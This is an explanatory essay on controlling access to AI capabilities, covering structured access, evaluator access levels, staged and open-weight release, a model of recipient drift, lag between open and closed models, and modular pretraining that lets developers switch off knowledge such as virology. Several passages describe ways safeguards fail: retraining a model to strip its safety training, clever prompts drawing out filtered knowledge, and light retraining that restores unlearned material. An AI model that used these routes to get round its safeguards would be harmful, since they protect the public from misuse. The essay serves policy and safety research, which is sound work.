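A capability can be divisible without being revocable, or the reverse. A shipment of chips is divisible, since an exporter can send 100 or 10,000, but the exporter can't switch the chips off once they arrive. A hosted model that answers every question or none is revocable but not divisible. When a grant is divisible but permanent, graduated access lets the grantor increase what a recipient has but not reduce it. If a recipient's score falls from 80 to 30, the grantor can refuse the next request, but the recipient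 keeps whatever it received at 80.

### From a chat window to a copy of the weights

AI developers have more choice than most grantors about whether access can be taken back. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use, so a developer can let people use the model without giving them the file. This approach, which Shevlane calls structured access, needs "use controls", which govern who may use the model and for what, and controls that stop users from altering the model or building their own version. Without the second kind, a user could retrain the model until its safeguards were gone.

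*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website or app, API access, downloadable weights, and full openness, which adds the training data and code.

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access between an API and a download, meant for evaluators, the outside specialists who test models for dangerous abilities. With "black-box" access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes from versions of the model without the usual refusals. "Grey-box" access also lets them fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and see the probability it assigned to each possible next word. With "white-box" access, they can examine and change the model's internal calculations.

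| What the recipient gets | What the owner can still do | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A website or app | Filter, log and limit requests, update the model, cut off access | Control over answers the user has already seen |
| An API | The same | A direct view of the people who use the recipient's software |
| Fine-tuning on the owner's servers | The same, and reject training data | Confidence that the original safety training still works |
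| A view of the model's internals | The same | Secrecy about the design, which may help the recipient rebuild parts of the model |
| A copy of the weights | Refuse future versions | Filters, logs, limits, updates and the cut-off |

Most of the ability to take back access is lost in the last row, when the weights are published. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats publication as a break in the scale because none of the earlier controls work after it.

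Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can inspect a model deeply while its weights stay on the developer's servers, by using white-box tools through an API. A developer still can't tell from a level's label alone whether it can take access back. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the same three levels but includes the weights in the highest one, and someone who can read every weight can presumably copy them.

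Hurel and colleagues also recommend time limits on evaluators' access. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that close automatically, like those auditors have in other industries. Access would then end without anyone having to remove it, unlike access under a clearance.

A developer can try to keep some control over a copy of a model it has released. Shevlane lists software keys that expire, weights that work properly only with a secret code, and models designed to break if anyone retrains them. A determined attacker may defeat all of these, and the developer can't see what happens on someone else's computer. The developer could also limit downloads to approved people. Solaiman considers this unreliable, since any of them could pass the file on, but thinks it is still a barrier.

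Releasing a model in stages doesn't let the developer take it back either. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it studied possible misuse. OpenAI could have stopped at any stage but could not have recalled a size it had already published. Shevlane adds that the smaller versions were worse at everything, useful or harmful, so limiting size was a poor way to control what people did with them. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

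### Twenty years with and without a cut-off

Suppose reliable recipients become unreliable at a rate of 1% a year, and a grant lasts 20 years. The chance that a recipient has changed by year *t* is 1 − e^(−0.01*t*). If the grant is permanent, the expected time in unreliable hands is the sum of that chance over the 20 years:

∫₀²⁰ (1 − e^(−0.01*t*)) d*t* = 20 − (1 − e^(−0.2)) / 0.01 ≈ 1.9 years

About 181 of every 1,000 recipients become unreliable, and they then keep the capability for an average of just over ten years.

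Suppose the grantor hosts the capability and cuts recipients off half a year after they become unreliable. The expected time that an unreliable recipient has access is then 0.181 × 0.5, or about 0.09 years, roughly a twentieth of what it is when access can't be withdrawn. This depends on noticing the change. If the grantor instead checks every five years and each check catches half of those who have changed, as in one case of the earlier drift model, the figure is about 0.9 years, so the right to withdraw access would only halve the exposure.

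A permanent grant therefore needs a stricter entry requirement, because the grantor has to judge how reliable the recipient will be over the next 20 years. Suppose a year of access in reliable hands brings a benefit of 1 and a year in unreliable hands does harm of 5. A permanent grant is then worth making only if the chance that the recipient is already unreliable is below about 8%. With the half-year cut-off, the limit is about 88%. If the harm is 10 a year, a permanent grant isn't worth making even to someone who is certain to be reliable on the first day, since the expected harm of 18.7 exceeds the expected benefit of 18.1.

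The 88% limit is far too lenient for most real cases, because the calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily. If a recipient can do all the damage in one afternoon, cutting off access six months later prevents none of it, and hosted access needs as high a bar as a permanent grant. Peter Williams's case was in between. He spread his thefts over three years, so removing his access after six months would probably have prevented most of them.

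### What the recipient keeps

Cutting off a user's access to a hosted model doesn't erase what the user learned from it. A testing firm that loses access still has every exploit it saved, and its staff remember how the exploits worked. Robert Hoffman, the submarine specialist, likewise remembered Navy secrets after he retired.

A user can also save many answers and train another model on them. Shevlane suggests quotas on requests, which slow this down. Quotas also limit ordinary theft. If a dishonest firm can obtain one new exploit a week, it will have 26 when the grantor cuts it off after half a year, whereas a firm with the weights could keep making them after that.

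The 26 exploits will lose much of their value as people install fixes, but a method for making a virus more dangerous could stay useful for decades. Hosted access is therefore probably a better safeguard for cyber capabilities than for biological ones. If a few answers would be enough to cause a disaster, the grantor should vet users of a hosted model almost as strictly as it would vet people receiving the weights.

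### The case for publishing the weights

Supporters of open weights don't consider it a defect that access can't be withdrawn. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. Neither the broadcaster nor the farmers had to ask a company's permission, and no company can take the models away.

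That independence also protects people from a grantor's mistakes. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 cut off users nobody suspected of wrongdoing, but it would not have affected a hospital running its own copy of an open model. Hugging Face was similarly able to fall back on an open model during the July attack.

Solaiman's argument is more about power. If a few rich companies keep the strongest models to themselves, they decide how the technology develops and which outsiders may study it. Most of these companies are in Western countries, but people all over the world use their systems.

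Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets people use it without giving them a say in how others use it. Wider access also may not help the weak much. For example, handcuffs are useful mainly to police, who have the legal right to use them, and an employee can't use surveillance software on the boss. Shevlane would rather have governments or independent bodies set the rules for access. That would address some of the worry about companies, but it wouldn't satisfy the broadcaster's wish to depend on nobody.

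The two sides also disagree about security. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Zhang similarly argues that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to cover every weakness. Hugging Face's experience shows that an open model can help a skilled security team, but most hospitals don't have one.

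Someone who accepts the critics' view of security might still think that withholding a model achieves little if people can download a similar one. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. It depends on how far open models are behind the withheld one.

### How much time withholding buys

Several groups measured this lag in 2026 by taking the best open model and finding when a closed model first matched it. The research institute Epoch AI and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compared cyber ability.

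| What the group compared | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, average for January to May | Several | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, 3 December | Amazon Ergo (US) | 6 months | Raschka |
| Cyber ability, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber ability, October | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |

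AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model from four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched one from seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, so the lag had shrunk by the middle of the year. Lee and Barry's later figure is at the top of AISI's range for GLM-5.2, which could mean that the lag has stopped shrinking or that the two groups use different tests.

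These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

A lag of months can also mean a large difference in what the models can do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, then the strongest open model on offensive cyber tasks, well behind the leading American models and unable to complete the hardest exploits. It did not refuse to help with exploit development and attacks.

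A lag of about six months would greatly change the worked example. A company that gives a reliable recipient a permanent copy of its model can never take that copy back, but after six months anyone could download something similar. At a drift rate of 1% a year, the expected time the copy spends with an unreliable recipient before then is 0.01 × 0.5² / 2 years, or about 11 hours. For a carefully chosen recipient, drift hardly matters over so short a period, though a leak still does.

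Publishing the weights for everyone is different, because many of the people who download them will be unreliable from the start, and they will get the capability six months sooner. How much those months matter depends on what defenders would do with them. Six months is less than a third of the roughly 21 months Anthropic's partners would need to publish their backlog of flaws, but defenders could still fix the most dangerous ones first.

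A company about to publish the fifth model of a given strength can fairly argue that it adds little marginal risk, but the company that published the first one could not. Zhang notes that people often struggle even to agree on what to compare a new model with. The argument from marginal risk doesn't apply to capabilities that nobody else is about to publish, such as the name of an informant or the design of a nuclear weapon.

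### Modules that a company can switch off

Companies keep cyber and biological access separate mainly by training models to refuse and by filtering requests and answers. The knowledge stays in the model, so a clever prompt may still bring it out. It is more secure to train a separate model for each group of recipients and leave the forbidden subjects out of its training data, but training five such models costs about five times as much as training one.

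In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a method called GRAM, which needs less computation. They give each layer of the network a large core and a small extra module for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module both process it. Training always adjusts the virology module but, in the main test, adjusted the core only half the time, so the specialised knowledge collects in the module. When the text is about none of the sensitive subjects, training adjusts the core and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

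After training, the company can switch off the virology module for anyone who lacks approval. Four modules allow 2⁴, or 16, combinations from a single training run.

To measure how much a model knew about a subject, Roland and colleagues compared how well it predicted text on that subject with an ordinary model trained on everything:

compute ratio = (training the ordinary model needs to do equally well) / (its full training)

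A ratio of 1 means that the model performs as well as the ordinary one. The first test of GRAM used a very small model trained on children's stories. With the module for stories about alien encounters on, the model scored 0.99 on those stories. It scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, whose module was off, while a model never trained on such stories scored 0.65. Neither of the last two scores was close to zero, presumably because a model that has learned English can predict much of any story.

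The main test used a model with 800 million parameters, or weights. Its four modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with four other methods:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Train a separate model for each set of subjects | Removed knowledge well, at five times the training cost |
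| GRAM | Train one model with a module for each subject | Close to filtering, at the cost of one model |
| LoRA | Train the core first, then a small add-on for each subject | Close to filtering, but worse with several add-ons running together |
| Full fine-tuning | Train the core first, then a whole copy for each subject | Similar, but the company has to run several models |
| Unlearning | Train on everything, then try to make the model forget | A little retraining restored most of the knowledge |

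The retraining in the last row used only about half a million tokens (words or parts of words) on each forbidden subject. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more text and computing power could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

GRAM had its clearest advantage when the labels were incomplete. Nobody can reliably sort the internet by subject, so the researchers repeated the test with labels on only half of the training text. The average score on forbidden subjects was 0.60 with GRAM, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled virology papers as ordinary text, so the core learned virology from them. With GRAM, much of that knowledge apparently went into the module that already specialised in virology.

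The team also compared GRAM, LoRA and filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the less it knew about the switched-off subjects relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and the harder it was to restore the knowledge. These results are encouraging, but the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and it measured how well the models predict text, not whether they could help someone build a weapon. It did not test GRAM at the scale of the leading commercial models, or whether the separation remains after the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

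A company can also turn a module partway up, which restores the knowledge gradually without changing the core's performance. In principle, this allows a continuous scale of access to a single subject. But a virology module at half strength would presumably be worse for vaccine research as well as for weapons. Shevlane made the same complaint about the smaller versions of GPT-2. Modules also can't separate attack from defence when both use the same knowledge. An honest security-testing firm needs the same cybersecurity module as a thief, so the company still has to decide whether to trust the firm.

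Modules may be more useful when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. The developer could remove the virology module before publication and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved researchers. The broadcaster in New Zealand would still have everything it needed, while someone who wanted the virology knowledge would have to apply for access or find the data and computing power to teach it to the published model again.
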